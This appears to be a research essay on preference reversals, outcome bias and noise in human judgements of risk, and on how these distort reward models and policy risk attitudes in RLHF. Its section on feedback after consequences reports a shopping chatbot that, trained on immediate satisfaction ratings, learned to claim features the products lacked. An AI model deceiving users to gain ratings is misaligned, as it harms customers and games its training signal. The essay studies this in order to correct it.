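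That does not establish that people's preferences are stable. Even the second row's assumptions permit half of all possible combinations of the two shares, so many groups with unstable preferences would pass. The newer experiments allow a stronger test because they link each person's choices to their valuations. If someone prices a lottery at 8 dollars when the average price is 10, some of the difference is probably error, so their true value is likely to be between 8 and 10. They should therefore usually keep the lottery if offered 8 dollars for it. But O'Donoghue and colleagues found that 55% of people in this position took the safe option.

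They then assumed that preferences and errors both follow normal distributions, which let them estimate the average value implied by choices separately from the one implied by valuations. The newer data contain 84 groupings, each with one valuation task, several related choices and an average of 815 people. The two averages differed significantly in 77% of the groupings under one estimation method and in 82% under another.

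Yet the differences had no consistent direction. Choices showed more risk aversion in 54% of groupings by the first method and 48% by the second. The kind of comparison mattered more. O'Donoghue and colleagues estimated how often people would take the safe option if it matched both their own stated value and the average one. If preferences were stable, the figure would be 50%. Their first method gave 63% for a sure amount against a lottery with two outcomes, 42% against a lottery with three, and 54% when both options were two-outcome lotteries. The usual claim that choosing makes people more cautious may therefore result in large part from the kinds of bets that experimenters have used.

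The stronger test depends on stronger assumptions, at least one of which looks doubtful. The valuations were lopsided, with a median 2.77 dollars above the mean, so some of the rejections could come from assuming the wrong shape for the noise rather than from a change in preference. The estimates also imply that choices are roughly twice as variable as valuations, the same ratio as in the example above.

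Collins and James changed the pricing task and arrived at a mixed explanation. They gave people cash and asked for the lowest chance of winning a prize at which they would swap the cash for a lottery. A random draw between 0 and 1 then set the lottery's actual chance, and the swap took place only if the draw was higher than the stated chance. This is the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak rule with probabilities in place of prices. It produced fewer reversals than ordinary prices did, and Pavlo Blavatskyy's model of noisy choice could explain the rest.

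However, Collins and James also estimated each person's risk attitude from each procedure, and the estimates were uncorrelated. People who were erratic in one task tended to be erratic in the others, but their caution in one task did not predict their caution in the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a single stable risk attitude. O'Donoghue and colleagues found more agreement, with correlations between choices and valuations mostly from 0.31 to 0.42 before any adjustment for noise. Answers can also agree because the same mistake affects both tasks. Collins and James add that fewer reversals do not imply better reasoning, because some of the more error-prone behaviour in their experiment went with fewer reversals.

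### Noise that pushes answers in one direction

Shubatt and Yang argue that noise in valuations doesn't cancel out over many answers, as symmetric noise would, because people who are unsure of a value tend to give answers near the middle of the scale. This tendency is stronger when a lottery is harder to compare with the amounts on a price list.

Comparing a bet with a sum of money is harder when the two look less alike. A 94% chance of 4.75 dollars is close to having 4.75 dollars, so most people can price it fairly accurately. A 19% chance of 23.50 dollars is harder to price because they have to weigh a big prize against a small probability. Suppose a risk-averse person really values the safer bet at 4.30 dollars and the long shot at 3.50. A price list for each bet runs from zero to its prize, so the midpoints are 2.38 and 11.75. If uncertainty moves the safer bet's price 5% of the way to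 its midpoint and the long shot's price 30% of the way, the prices become 4.20 and 5.98. The person then prices the long shot higher but chooses the safer bet, because they value it more.

Shubatt and Yang tested their measure of difficulty on over a million decisions across nearly 10,000 choice problems involving lotteries. When people faced the same problem again, they changed their answer 16% of the time on the easiest comparisons and nearly 30% of the time on the hardest. The relationship held after controlling for the difference in value between the lotteries, so closeness in value does not fully explain it.

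Their account also implies that experimenters can move the distortion from one bet to the other. Suppose people state a probability equivalent for each bet, meaning the chance of winning 24 dollars that they consider as good as the bet. The long shot then resembles what they are comparing it with, and the safer bet is harder to value. In Shubatt and Yang's experiments, the overall reversal between choices and valuations disappeared when people stated probability equivalents. They got the same result for delayed payments when they asked for a delay instead of a price. Similarly, people seemed to overweight small probabilities when they stated certainty equivalents, and to underweight them when they stated probability equivalents.

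Scale compatibility also predicts much of this, since a probability scale should draw attention to probabilities. An experiment in Shubatt and Yang (2026), *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, helps to separate the two accounts. In it, 252 participants valued pairs of lotteries with equal expected values. The pairs ranged from a 2% chance of $30 (risky) and a 20% chance of $3 (safe) to an 18% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $27. Participants filled in four kinds of price list, two in dollars and two in probabilities. The table shows which lottery they valued more highly.

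| What the person states | Pairs with a small safe prize (3 or 6 dollars) | Pairs with a large safe prize (24 or 27 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| A prize to win with a 20% chance | Risky | Safe |
| A prize to win with a 50% chance | Risky | Risky |
| A chance of winning 30 dollars | Safe | Risky |
| A chance of winning 40 dollars | Safe | Safe |

No two of the four lists ranked the lotteries in the same way, though all four should have. The unit of the answer can't be the only cause, because the two dollar lists disagreed with each other, and so did the two probability lists. A drift of answers toward the middle of the plausible range fits the results better. For example, one list asks what chance of winning $30 would be worth as much as each lottery. For a 20% chance of $3, the answer should be about 2%, which is near the bottom of the plausible range of 0 to 20%, so the drift raises it. For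 a 20% chance of $27, the answer should be about 18%, which is near the top, so the drift lowers it.

In every comparison between lists whose overall rankings conflicted, at least half of the participants contradicted themselves. Unbiased noise can't easily explain that unless people's errors on different lists are related, even if people differ in their preferences and in how noisy their answers are. One weakness is that Shubatt and Yang filled in some answers themselves. For example, they assumed that a person would match a 20% chance of 3 dollars with exactly 3 dollars on a list of 20% chances. This assumption is reasonable, but it removes all noise from one side of those comparisons.

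Median prices also provide evidence against unbiased noise. According to Shubatt and Yang's 2024 paper, Blavatskyy's model can produce reversals in individual answers but not a systematic reversal between choices and median prices. A drift to the middle can produce both, and they found both in their experiments.

Other researchers trace distorted values to the way people represent numbers. In Khaw and co-authors' model, people have no taste for or against risk, and their bids for lotteries are the best possible response to their imprecise perception of amounts and probabilities. The model implies that the size of the stakes should affect risk attitudes more when people assign dollar values than when they make choices. O'Donoghue and colleagues describe related work by Bouchouicha, Oprea, Vieider and Wu (2026), who use noisy mental coding to explain why people answer differently when the same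 choices appear in a list rather than separately.

Some of the evidence that difficulty explains so much comes from riskless "mirrors" of lotteries, and this evidence is disputed. The mirror of a 10% chance of 25 dollars is 10% of 25 dollars for certain, or 2.50 dollars. In several experiments people misvalued the mirrors in much the same way as the lotteries, which suggests that their errors came mostly from hard arithmetic rather than from risk. But *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity: Comment* traces this result to the 75% of participants who got comprehension questions wrong. The other 25% mostly valued the mirrors correctly and still valued the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. So at least some people probably weight probabilities unevenly even when they understand the task. The criticism doesn't apply to the four-list experiment, where the same lotteries changed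 places from one list to the next.

### What should happen when the format changes

Each explanation implies that some changes of format would bring choices and valuations together and that others would not.

| Explanation | Should reduce reversals | Should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Scale compatibility | Asking for an answer that isn't in money | A new payment rule with the same price question |
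| Regret | Asking for one ranking of all the options, which cannot contain a circle | Replacing each price with separate choices between the bet and sure amounts |
| Failure of the pricing rule | Removing the random counteroffer | Changing the wording while keeping the rule |
| Unequal, symmetric noise | Taking the majority of many answers from the same person | A new unit that leaves the noise unchanged |
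| Drift to the middle of the scale | A yardstick that is equally easy to compare with both bets | Taking the majority of many answers on the same scale |

Repeating the question shows the difference between the two kinds of noise most clearly. Suppose a person values the lottery at 10 dollars and the sure offer is 8 dollars. If their errors are symmetric, most of their choices and most of their prices will favour the lottery, however erratic they are. If the price list instead pulls their typical price down to 7 dollars, most of their prices will favour the sure offer, and asking again with the same list will only make the wrong answer look more certain.

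## Does the rater judge the gamble or the way it turned out?

People in the experiments described so far knew the odds, but raters who train AI systems usually don't. They see a recording of what an agent did and what happened next, such as a robot's movement, a finished game, or a patch and its test run. If the bold patch worked, the recording shows a complete repair but not the 20% chance that the patch would break the checkout page. A rater who prefers that recording may think the patch was a good bet, or may just like how it turned out.

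### Why comparing outcomes can hide the better action

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give a small example in which this difference decides everything. An agent makes a single decision. The safe action always pays 0. The risky action pays either a win or −10, with equal chance. Suppose first that the win is 11, and then that it is 9:

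$$0.5\times 11+0.5\times(-10)=0.5\qquad\qquad 0.5\times 9+0.5\times(-10)=-0.5$$

The agent should gamble in the first case and play safe in the second. But only three recordings are possible: the safe action, the risky action with a win, and the risky action with a loss. Raters who compare outcomes without error will rank the win first, the safe action second and the loss last, whether the win is worth 11 or 9. Even unlimited comparisons of this kind can't reveal which case is the true one. A reward model that scored the win at 9 when it was worth 11 would fit every answer, and the policy trained on it would choose the safe action when it should gamble.

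Oddly, careless raters would help show whether the gamble is worth taking. Suppose their answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, with enough noise that a gap of 10 in value acts like a gap of 1 in score. They then prefer the safe action to a loss worth 10 less 73% of the time. They prefer the win to the safe action 75% of the time if the win is worth 11 more, and 71% of the time if it is worth 9 more. So the gamble is worth taking if raters prefer the win to the safe action more often than they prefer the safe action to the loss. This works only if both comparisons are equally noisy, and Shubatt and Yang's results on difficulty give some reason to doubt that they are.

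The problem gets worse if the reward model scores the action without seeing its outcome, as it would if it read the code of a patch but not the test run. In Knox and colleagues' example, the risky action would beat the safe one in half of their comparisons, so the two would get equal scores even if the win were worth 1,000. Likewise, someone who plays both the P-bet and the dollar bet will like the P-bet's result better 25 times in 36, because the dollar bet comes out ahead only when it wins. Raising the dollar bet's prize from 16 dollars to 1,600 wouldn't change that. Labels based on single outcomes favor actions that usually turn out better, regardless of how much is at stake when they don't.

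### Three models of what raters respond to

Whether this happens in practice depends on what people respond to when they compare two clips of behaviour. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes three possibilities. Under each, a clip gets a number, and the difference between two clips' numbers goes into the logistic function as before. Let V\*(s) be the total reward that an agent can expect from situation s if it acts as well as possible, and let Q\*(s, a) be the total it can expect if it first takes action a and then acts as well as possible.

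- Partial return is the sum of the rewards within the clip, Σr.
- Change in expected return is Σr + V\*(end) − V\*(start). It adds the prospects at the end of the clip and subtracts those at the start.
- Regret is the sum of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) over the clip's steps, or how much the agent's decisions cost it on average compared with the best ones. Lower is better. (It isn't the regret of Loomes and Sugden's theory, which concerns what the other option would have paid.)

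The table applies all three to the safe and risky actions.

| Recording | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win worth 11: safe action | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Win worth 11: risky action, won | 11 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Win worth 11: risky action, lost | −10 | −10.5 | 0 |
| Win worth 9: safe action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win worth 9: risky action, won | 9 | 9 | 0.5 |
| Win worth 9: risky action, lost | −10 | −10 | 0.5 |

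Under partial return and change in expected return, luck counts in full, and the three recordings have the same order in both halves of the table. A rater who follows regret ignores luck and judges the gamble. They like the risky action equally well whether it won or lost, and prefer it to the safe action only when the win is worth more than 10.

Partial return and change in expected return can rank clips differently when a clip ends before its consequences occur. Knox and colleagues imagine one car speeding towards a brick wall and another that scrapes a wall while escaping a crash. If the first clip ends just before the impact, it has the higher partial return because it contains no damage, whereas change in expected return takes the coming crash into account.

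Knox and colleagues tested partial return against regret on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who compared short clips of a delivery van on a grid. Regret predicted the answers better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. But the task had no chance events, and without them regret and change in expected return always agree. The data therefore show that people look beyond the rewards in the clip, but not whether they discount luck.

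To judge by regret, raters also have to know the odds and recognise the best action. Suppose the win is worth 9, but a rater wrongly believes the gamble succeeds 60% of the time. The rater then values the gamble at 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 10 = 1.4 and approves of taking it. A learning algorithm that knows the true odds, and assumes the rater does too, will infer that the win is worth more than 10. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, raise this objection and propose adding the rater's own estimate of what will follow, right or wrong, to the rewards in the clip. They prove that the true rewards can then be recovered even from raters with mistaken beliefs. The proof assumes raters think no clip changes the long-run future, so it doesn't cover Knox and colleagues' gamble, whose three endings are all permanent. If an agent could play the gamble repeatedly, though, a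 clip with one win and one loss would total 1 or −1, depending on the win's value, and raters could compare that with 0.

*SP3O* (2026) makes a weaker assumption than the regret model does, namely that raters understand what tends to happen under the policy they are evaluating. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regret to language models, on the grounds that people judge a response against better ones they can imagine.

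### Judging decisions by their results

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether people discount luck when they know the odds. They gave 40 people descriptions of choices between gambles and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking behind each choice, from −30 to 30. They told the raters that a fair roulette wheel had settled every gamble, and that the person choosing had known nothing more than the raters did.

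In one case, a man could take 200 dollars for certain or gamble on an 80% chance of 300. His decision to gamble got an average rating of 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The result of the gamble also affected his rating when he took the 200 dollars, which was 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Across the four choices in the experiment, a good result raised the rating of a gamble by about 10 points, and a bad result for the rejected option raised the rating of a choice by about 5.

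Raters seem to mix a judgement of the decision with a reaction to the outcome. In another case, they saw a choice between 100 dollars for certain and a 50% chance of 200. They gave gamblers who won a rating of 3.0, but gave people who took the sure money 12.4 even when the gamble would have paid off. These ratings fit neither partial return, which would favour the 200 dollars, nor regret, which would ignore the result.

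The effect appears even in people who believe that outcomes should not count. In a separate experiment on medical decisions, Baron and Hershey asked eight of their participants whether outcomes should count, and seven said no. Those seven still gave higher ratings to decisions that had turned out well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated part of that experiment with 692 people, each of whom read about one heart operation that had either succeeded or failed. This is closer to a rater's situation, because nobody could compare the two versions and notice that the decision was the same. The average ratings of the two versions differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect, and by 0.64 among people who said that the outcome should not matter.

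Judging by results is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome is fair evidence when the rater doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, or doesn't know the odds. Suppose a rater thinks the bold patch is equally likely to have a 50% or a 90% chance of working. The rater's overall estimate is 70%, which should rise to 76% if the patch works and fall to 57% if it breaks the page. Raters of AI systems are often in this position, so some of their sensitivity to outcomes is reasonable. But a label doesn't record how much of that sensitivity came from sensible updating and how much from a reaction to luck.

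### Changing only the question

If raters mix the two judgements, developers could try asking for just one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this with the delivery van. Their raters first learned what every object on the grid was worth and then compared pairs of short paths. One group answered the ordinary question, "Which path do you prefer?" Other groups answered a different question about the same paths.

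The first version had no chance events. For the second, the researchers added tunnels that sent the van to another tunnel at random. Entering a tunnel is a good bet when the van is far from its destination, because the van will probably come out nearer. It is a bad bet when the van is already close, even if the van happens to come out closer still. In the second version, a path can score differently on regret than on change in expected return.

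The researchers measured whether the new wording made the answers fit the intended model better, and whether a reward function learned from those answers led to near-optimal driving more often. Each row of the table compares a group with a control group of the same size.

| World | Question | Raters | Change in answers | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chance | "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | 9 | Towards partial return, significant | Better |
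| No chance | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | 9 | Towards regret, not significant | Better |
| Random tunnels | "Which path do you prefer to start with?" | 10 | Towards change in expected return, not significant; towards regret, significant | Better |
| Random tunnels | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | 10 | Towards regret, not significant | Better with more data, equal or worse with less |

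The last row matters most here because it is the only one in which a question about the decision could have led people to discount luck. The question had no clear effect. By one measure, answers moved slightly away from regret, as an error-free follower of regret would have agreed with 61% of them, compared with 66% in the control group. This is less surprising given that Baron and Hershey's participants also judged by results when asked about the quality of thinking. The wording "prefer to start with" did push answers towards regret, although it was meant to do something else.

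The experiments were small, and their statistical tests treated each answer as independent even though each rater gave dozens, so one or two unusual raters could have produced or hidden an effect. The most secure finding is that a few words can change what a reward model learns, but we don't yet know which words will make raters judge the gamble rather than how it turned out.

Stronger interventions worked better, but the researchers tested them in worlds without chance. When they displayed each path's regret or partial return next to it, about 75% of answers agreed with the number shown, compared with 56% and 49% in the control group. Training ten people to calculate either number also shifted their answers significantly. But the people who learned "regret" were taught the formula for change in expected return, which is simpler and gives the same result when nothing is random. In a world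 with tunnels, that training would have taught them to favor paths that turned out well by luck.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest deliberately collecting judgements of both outcomes and decisions. Judgements of outcomes show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and judgements of decisions show that buying the ticket was a mistake. In the safe-or-risky example, the first kind would rank the three outcomes, and the second would show whether the win is worth more than 10.

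### Watching many outcomes instead of one

Developers could also let raters watch an action play out many times, so that lucky and unlucky runs both appear. But people who learn the odds by watching choose differently from people who read them. In the usual experiment, a person has two buttons, one for each option, and can press them as often as they like. Each press shows a random outcome from that option. The person then makes a single real choice.

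Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, give the example of a sure loss of 3 against a 10% chance of losing 32. Most people who read the odds accept the sure loss, while most who sample the outcomes take the risk. The same happens with gains. According to *Decomposing Intolerance of Uncertainty*, most people prefer a sure 3 dollars to an 80% chance of 4 dollars when the odds are described, but prefer the gamble after sampling both options.

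A 2018 meta-analysis by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig gives the average size of this gap. When one option was risky and the other safe, choice percentages differed by 18.7 points between people who read a description of the options and people who sampled them. When both options were risky, the gap was 7 points. For outcomes with a probability of 5% or less, it was 13.3 points, and people acted as if rare events mattered too much when described and too little when sampled.

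Small samples explain part of this gap. Someone who draws seven times from the gamble on losing 32 has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. People also give extra weight to the latest outcomes. However, *Decomposing Intolerance of Uncertainty* reports that the gap remains even when the frequencies people see match the stated odds. The gap doesn't require rare events either. *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* (Ludvig and Spetch, 2011) used gambles with two equally likely outcomes and found that people who learned from experience took more risks with gains than with losses, the opposite of the usual pattern for described gambles. *Experience and rationality under risk* adds that the gap was originally a finding about choices, so it does not prove that people weight probabilities differently for described and experienced gambles.

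The gap is worrying when an agent's actions rarely fail but fail badly, because raters who watch a few runs will tend to approve of the risky action, while raters who read about its small chance of disaster will tend to reject it.

### Feedback after the consequences

Asking raters to judge before the outcome is known also causes problems, because they must predict the consequences and the AI system may influence that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS* with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot could see the prices and features of three products. A simulated customer had to ask about them, then bought one product or nothing. Buying nothing was worth 0, a product without the required feature was worth −1, and a suitable product was worth up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one.

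A larger language model played the customers and compared pairs of conversations, which gave 10,000 comparisons for training. In one condition it judged straight after the conversation. In the other it first saw a simulation of what happened after the purchase, such as whether the television had the resolution the customer wanted. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the real value to customers fell below zero, because the chatbot learned to claim features that the products didn't have. With hindsight feedback (RLHS), satisfaction and real value both rose. Liang and colleagues also report better results for RLHS in a study with human users.

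In this task, hindsight mostly revealed facts already settled when the customer bought the product, such as a television's resolution. With a real gamble, hindsight also reveals luck. Liang and colleagues define the value they want to maximise as an average over simulated outcomes, and a simulator can easily run the bold patch a hundred times. But if each rater sees one run and says which patch did better, the bold patch will win about 80 comparisons in 100, however much damage a broken checkout page does.

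Averaging numerical ratings over many runs could avoid this, provided the ratings are spaced like the raters' utilities. If raters give 5 to the win, 3 to the safe action and 1 to the loss, the gamble averages 3, the same as the safe action, and the difference between 11 and 9 disappears again. Developers could instead show each rater all the simulated outcomes and how often each one occurred. The rater would then judge a described gamble, and the answer would again depend on whether the developers asked for a choice, a price or a rating.

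## What does a reward model learn from labels that depend on the question?

Developers usually turn people's answers about a gamble into pairs of a chosen and a rejected option, whichever question they asked. What a reward model learns from those pairs follows mathematically from its training loss, so the argument in this section is a derivation. Percentages without a source are illustrations.

Suppose a share *q* of the labels favour option A over option B, and let *d* be A's score minus B's. The average loss and its slope are

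$$L(d)=-q\log\sigma(d)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-d),\qquad \frac{dL}{dd}=\sigma(d)-q.$$

The loss is lowest where σ(*d*) equals *q*, which means that

$$d=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

With only two options, the difference between their scores is the logarithm of the odds in the labels, regardless of why the raters split as they did.

### Pooling choices and prices

Suppose 70% of raters choose the P-bet over the dollar bet. The reward model then scores the P-bet ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher than the dollar bet. If the developers instead ask for prices and mark the higher-priced bet as chosen, and 70% of raters put the higher price on the dollar bet, the P-bet scores 0.85 lower. Switching from choices to prices therefore changes which bet the trained policy takes, from the P-bet to the dollar bet.

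If the developers pool the two sets in equal numbers, half the labels favour each bet and the score gap is zero, which matches neither set of answers. Two identical bets would also get a gap of zero, so the model scores a sharp disagreement between formats the same way as indifference. Developers could also change which bet the policy takes just by collecting more labels of one kind. With three choices for every price comparison, the P-bet scores 0.41 higher than the other bet, and with three price comparisons for every choice, it scores 0.41 lower.

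In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean information that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model. An unrecorded elicitation format fits this definition, as do their own examples, which include the rater's identity and the criterion the rater applied. They prove that when raters compare every pair equally often, Bradley–Terry training ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option beats the others.

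A third option that seems irrelevant can therefore determine the order of the first two. Suppose the pooled data also include 4 dollars in cash, and raters choose the P-bet over the cash 60% of the time and the cash over the dollar bet 60% of the time. The two bets still tie when raters compare them directly, but the P-bet's fitted score is now 0.27 higher than the dollar bet's.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that pooling is harmless if the hidden context adds random variation of the same kind to every option independently, because the scores then rank the options by their average utility. Format effects don't seem to meet this condition, since pricing tends to raise the value given to the dollar bet in particular. For hidden context in general, they prove that no learning algorithm can always recover even the order of the average utilities, however many comparisons it gets.

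### Giving the model the format as an input

One possible fix is to record the question format and give it to the reward model along with the option, but this has no effect if the format only adds a constant to each option's score. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which each option's score is its own merit plus a term for its other features, and only the difference between the two scores affects the prediction. Both bets in a pair come with the same format, so the constant cancels and the gap is still zero.

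The format has to change how the model values the bets, for instance by giving the prize more weight under pricing. A neural network can learn this, and the scores then fit both sets of labels:

$$r(\text{P-bet},\text{choice})-r(\text{dollar bet},\text{choice})=0.85$$

$$r(\text{P-bet},\text{price})-r(\text{dollar bet},\text{price})=-0.85$$

Training the policy still requires a single score for each bet. Developers therefore have to choose a value for the format input, and setting it to "choice" or "price" determines which bet the policy takes. Averaging the scores from the two formats gives zero again. Recording the format preserves the disagreement between them, but someone still has to decide how to resolve it.

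A simpler model might let the format change only how noisy the answers are. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) multiply the reward by a scale that depends on information about the rater. A rater with a high scale reliably picks the better response, while a scale of zero or below means non-expert or even adversarial behaviour. If the scale depends on the format instead, this model can fit the reversal only by giving one format a scale of 1 and the other −1.

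The developers decide which format gets the −1. Liu and colleagues point out that developers cannot separate the scale from the reward using the data unless they fix part of the scale beforehand. Whichever format they fix at 1, choices or prices, the people who answered in the other format look adversarial.

### Where the policy's caution comes from

A question format can also change a policy's behaviour without changing how the options rank. Suppose raters compare finished repairs to the payment software. They prefer a partial repair to a broken checkout page 95% of the time, and a complete repair to a partial one 70% of the time. The gaps in score are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, so the broken page scores 0, the partial repair 2.94 and the complete repair 3.79.

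The policy must now choose between a certain partial repair and a bold patch, which has a probability *p* of a complete repair and otherwise breaks the page. To maximise expected reward, it takes the bold patch only if

$$3.79\,p>2.94,\qquad\text{that is, } p>78\%.$$

Although nobody asked the raters about a gamble, the policy has a definite risk preference and rejects a bold patch with a 70% chance of success.

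Next, the developers improve the display so that it highlights any faults a repair has left. Raters now prefer the complete repair 90% of the time. That gap grows to 2.20, the top score becomes 5.14, and the threshold falls to 57%. The same policy training now produces an agent that accepts the 70% gamble. The raters may value the three results exactly as before and just notice the remaining faults more often.

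To see what happened, write each gap as a difference in utility divided by the amount of noise in that comparison. Let Δ₁ and *s*₁ be the difference and the noise for partial repair against broken page, and Δ₂ and *s*₂ those for complete against partial repair. Then

$$\text{threshold}=\frac{\Delta_1/s_1}{\Delta_1/s_1+\Delta_2/s_2}.$$

If both comparisons are equally noisy, the noise cancels, and the threshold depends only on the raters' values. Halving the noise in both comparisons would double both gaps and leave their ratio unchanged. The clearer display reduced *s*₂ but not *s*₁, so it moved the threshold.

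| Situation | Partial repair beats broken page | Complete repair beats partial | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original display | 95% | 70% | 78% |
| Remaining faults highlighted | 95% | 90% | 57% |
| Half the noise in both comparisons | 99.7% | 84% | 78% |
| Fewer slips about broken pages only | 99% | 70% | 84% |

Suppose the raters think a partial repair is exactly halfway between the other two results, so their own threshold is 50%. They would still produce the labels in the first row if complete and partial repairs were about 3.5 times as hard to tell apart as partial repairs and broken pages. This is plausible, because a broken checkout page is obvious, but finding one unfixed fault in a long program takes work.

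Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy close to the starting model, and with that penalty a uniform change in noise does affect the policy. Suppose a bold patch has a 90% chance of success, the penalty has a weight of 1, and the starting model picks each patch half the time. The trained policy picks the bold patch 61% of the time with the original scores and 72% with doubled scores. It still starts to favour the bold patch at a 78% chance of success. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) points out that adjusting the penalty makes up for the difference when one set of scores is a multiple of the other.

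### Perfect raters and odd noise

The last row of the table shows that scores become sensitive to small changes in the labels when raters almost always prefer one outcome. Changing four labels in a hundred moved the threshold by six percentage points. If raters always prefer the partial repair to the broken page, the formula gives an infinite gap between the two scores.

This case is common because developers often collect only one label for each pair. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note that such labels could in principle push score gaps towards infinity, and that the smoothness of the neural network helps keep them finite. The model has to infer strength of preference from the labels on similar pairs. So the spacing of the scores, and therefore the policy's attitude to risk, depends partly on the network and on how long developers train it.

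Suppose raters made no mistakes, and half the labels compared partial repairs with broken pages while the other half compared complete repairs with partial ones. A model that started with all scores at zero and adjusted a separate score for each result would space the three evenly, because the better result would always win in both comparisons. The policy's threshold would then be 50%, however strongly the raters preferred one result to another. As in the safe-or-risky example, error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the results, not the spacing between them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) adds that noisy comparisons reveal the spacing only if the noise has the form that the model assumes.

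With other forms of noise, a reward model can even rank the options in the wrong order. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) explains that a person may choose an option more than half the time even though they value it less on average. Suppose A seems better than B by 1 on 70% of occasions and worse by 3 on the other 30%. The average difference is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the person values B more on average, but a logistic reward model trained on their choices would score A higher by 0.85.

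Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times to get around this. People usually decide faster when one option seems much better, so someone who usually picks A, but is very quick on the rare occasions they pick B, may have strong reasons for B. Kaufmann and co-authors also use agreement among raters as a sign of how strong a preference is. Agreement can help a model that would otherwise be trained on one label per pair, but it mixes preference with noise, as the percentages in the table do, because raters agree more when a display is clearer.

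### Correcting for the noise in each format

Mixing formats can also shift the threshold if one format is noisier than the other, even when both agree on how good each result is. O'Donoghue and colleagues estimated that choices are roughly twice as variable as valuations. For the raters who put a partial repair exactly halfway between a broken page and a complete repair, suppose that each half-step produces a gap of 0.85 when they choose and 1.69 when they state prices. If developers use prices to compare partial repairs with broken pages and choices to compare complete with partial repairs, the threshold is 1.69/(1.69 + 0.85) = 67%. If they swap the formats, it is 33%.

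Developers can correct for this if they measure the noise. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) criticise using one default noise level for every kind of feedback in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They propose a calibration stage in which people answer according to goals the researchers have set, so the researchers know the right answers. Dividing each format's gaps by its measured reliability would restore both half-steps above to 0.85 and the threshold to 50%.

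When a good estimate isn't available, Ghosal and colleagues advise erring toward underestimating people's reliability, because a learner that overestimates it fits their mistakes. This doesn't correct the threshold, since underestimating reliability by the same factor for both formats stretches all the scores equally and leaves any error in their ratio unchanged. Using one calibration figure per format also doesn't fix the first example, in which the same format was much noisier for one comparison than for the other. Fixing that would require calibration questions as hard as the real ones.

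*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* proposes avoiding log odds by training the reward model to predict raters' stated prices, with a penalty for the squared error. Each score then settles at the average price. If raters value the three repairs at 0, 60 and 100 dollars on average, the threshold is 60%, however much individual prices vary. This works only if raters' errors average out. Shubatt and Yang's evidence that uncertain prices drift toward the middle of the scale suggests that these errors often won't.

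Using prices as rewards also removes the rater's attitude to risk. The person with square-root utility finds a sure 25 dollars as good as a 50% chance of 100 dollars. A policy that maximises the average price would always choose the gamble, because its average is 50 dollars. The proposal assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to a rater, which excludes such people.

### When the policy inherits the raters' attitude

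A reward model is most likely to learn the raters' attitude to risk, as they express it in a particular format, when all the labels come from that format and the options are gambles with stated odds, because the model then scores the gamble itself. If the options are finished results, the labels contain no attitude to risk, and the format affects the policy by changing the order or spacing of the results' scores.

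When labels come from a mix of question formats, the policy learns a compromise between the attitudes to risk that those formats elicit. The compromise depends on the share of labels from each format, and possibly on which format was used to label which options. The resulting attitude may be one that nobody holds.

Pooling many raters has a similar effect even within a single format. A 70% majority for the complete repair could mean that every rater wavers, or that 70% always prefer it and 30% always prefer the partial one. Bradley–Terry training gives a gap of 0.85 either way. In the second case, the gap measures only the size of the majority, not how much anyone cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about grants for poorer students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, although the few who need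 them lose far more than the others gain. Raters with a strong and well-founded fear of a rare disaster could lose out in the same way.

A reward model is least reliable when it extrapolates, for example when it learns from gambles with a small chance of disaster and then guides a policy that faces much larger chances. Suppose a rater would give up at most 10 units of value to avoid a collision between a robot and a pedestrian that is otherwise certain to happen, but treats a 2% chance of a collision as 8%. This rater would give up at most 0.8 units to avoid the 2% risk. A reward model that assumes expected utility and uses the stated probability of 2% infers that a collision is as bad as losing 0.8/0.02 = 40 units. It predicts the rater's answers about 2% risks perfectly. But the policy it guides would give up as many as 20 units to avoid a 50% risk, while the rater, who treats 50% as about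 46%, would give up only 4.6.

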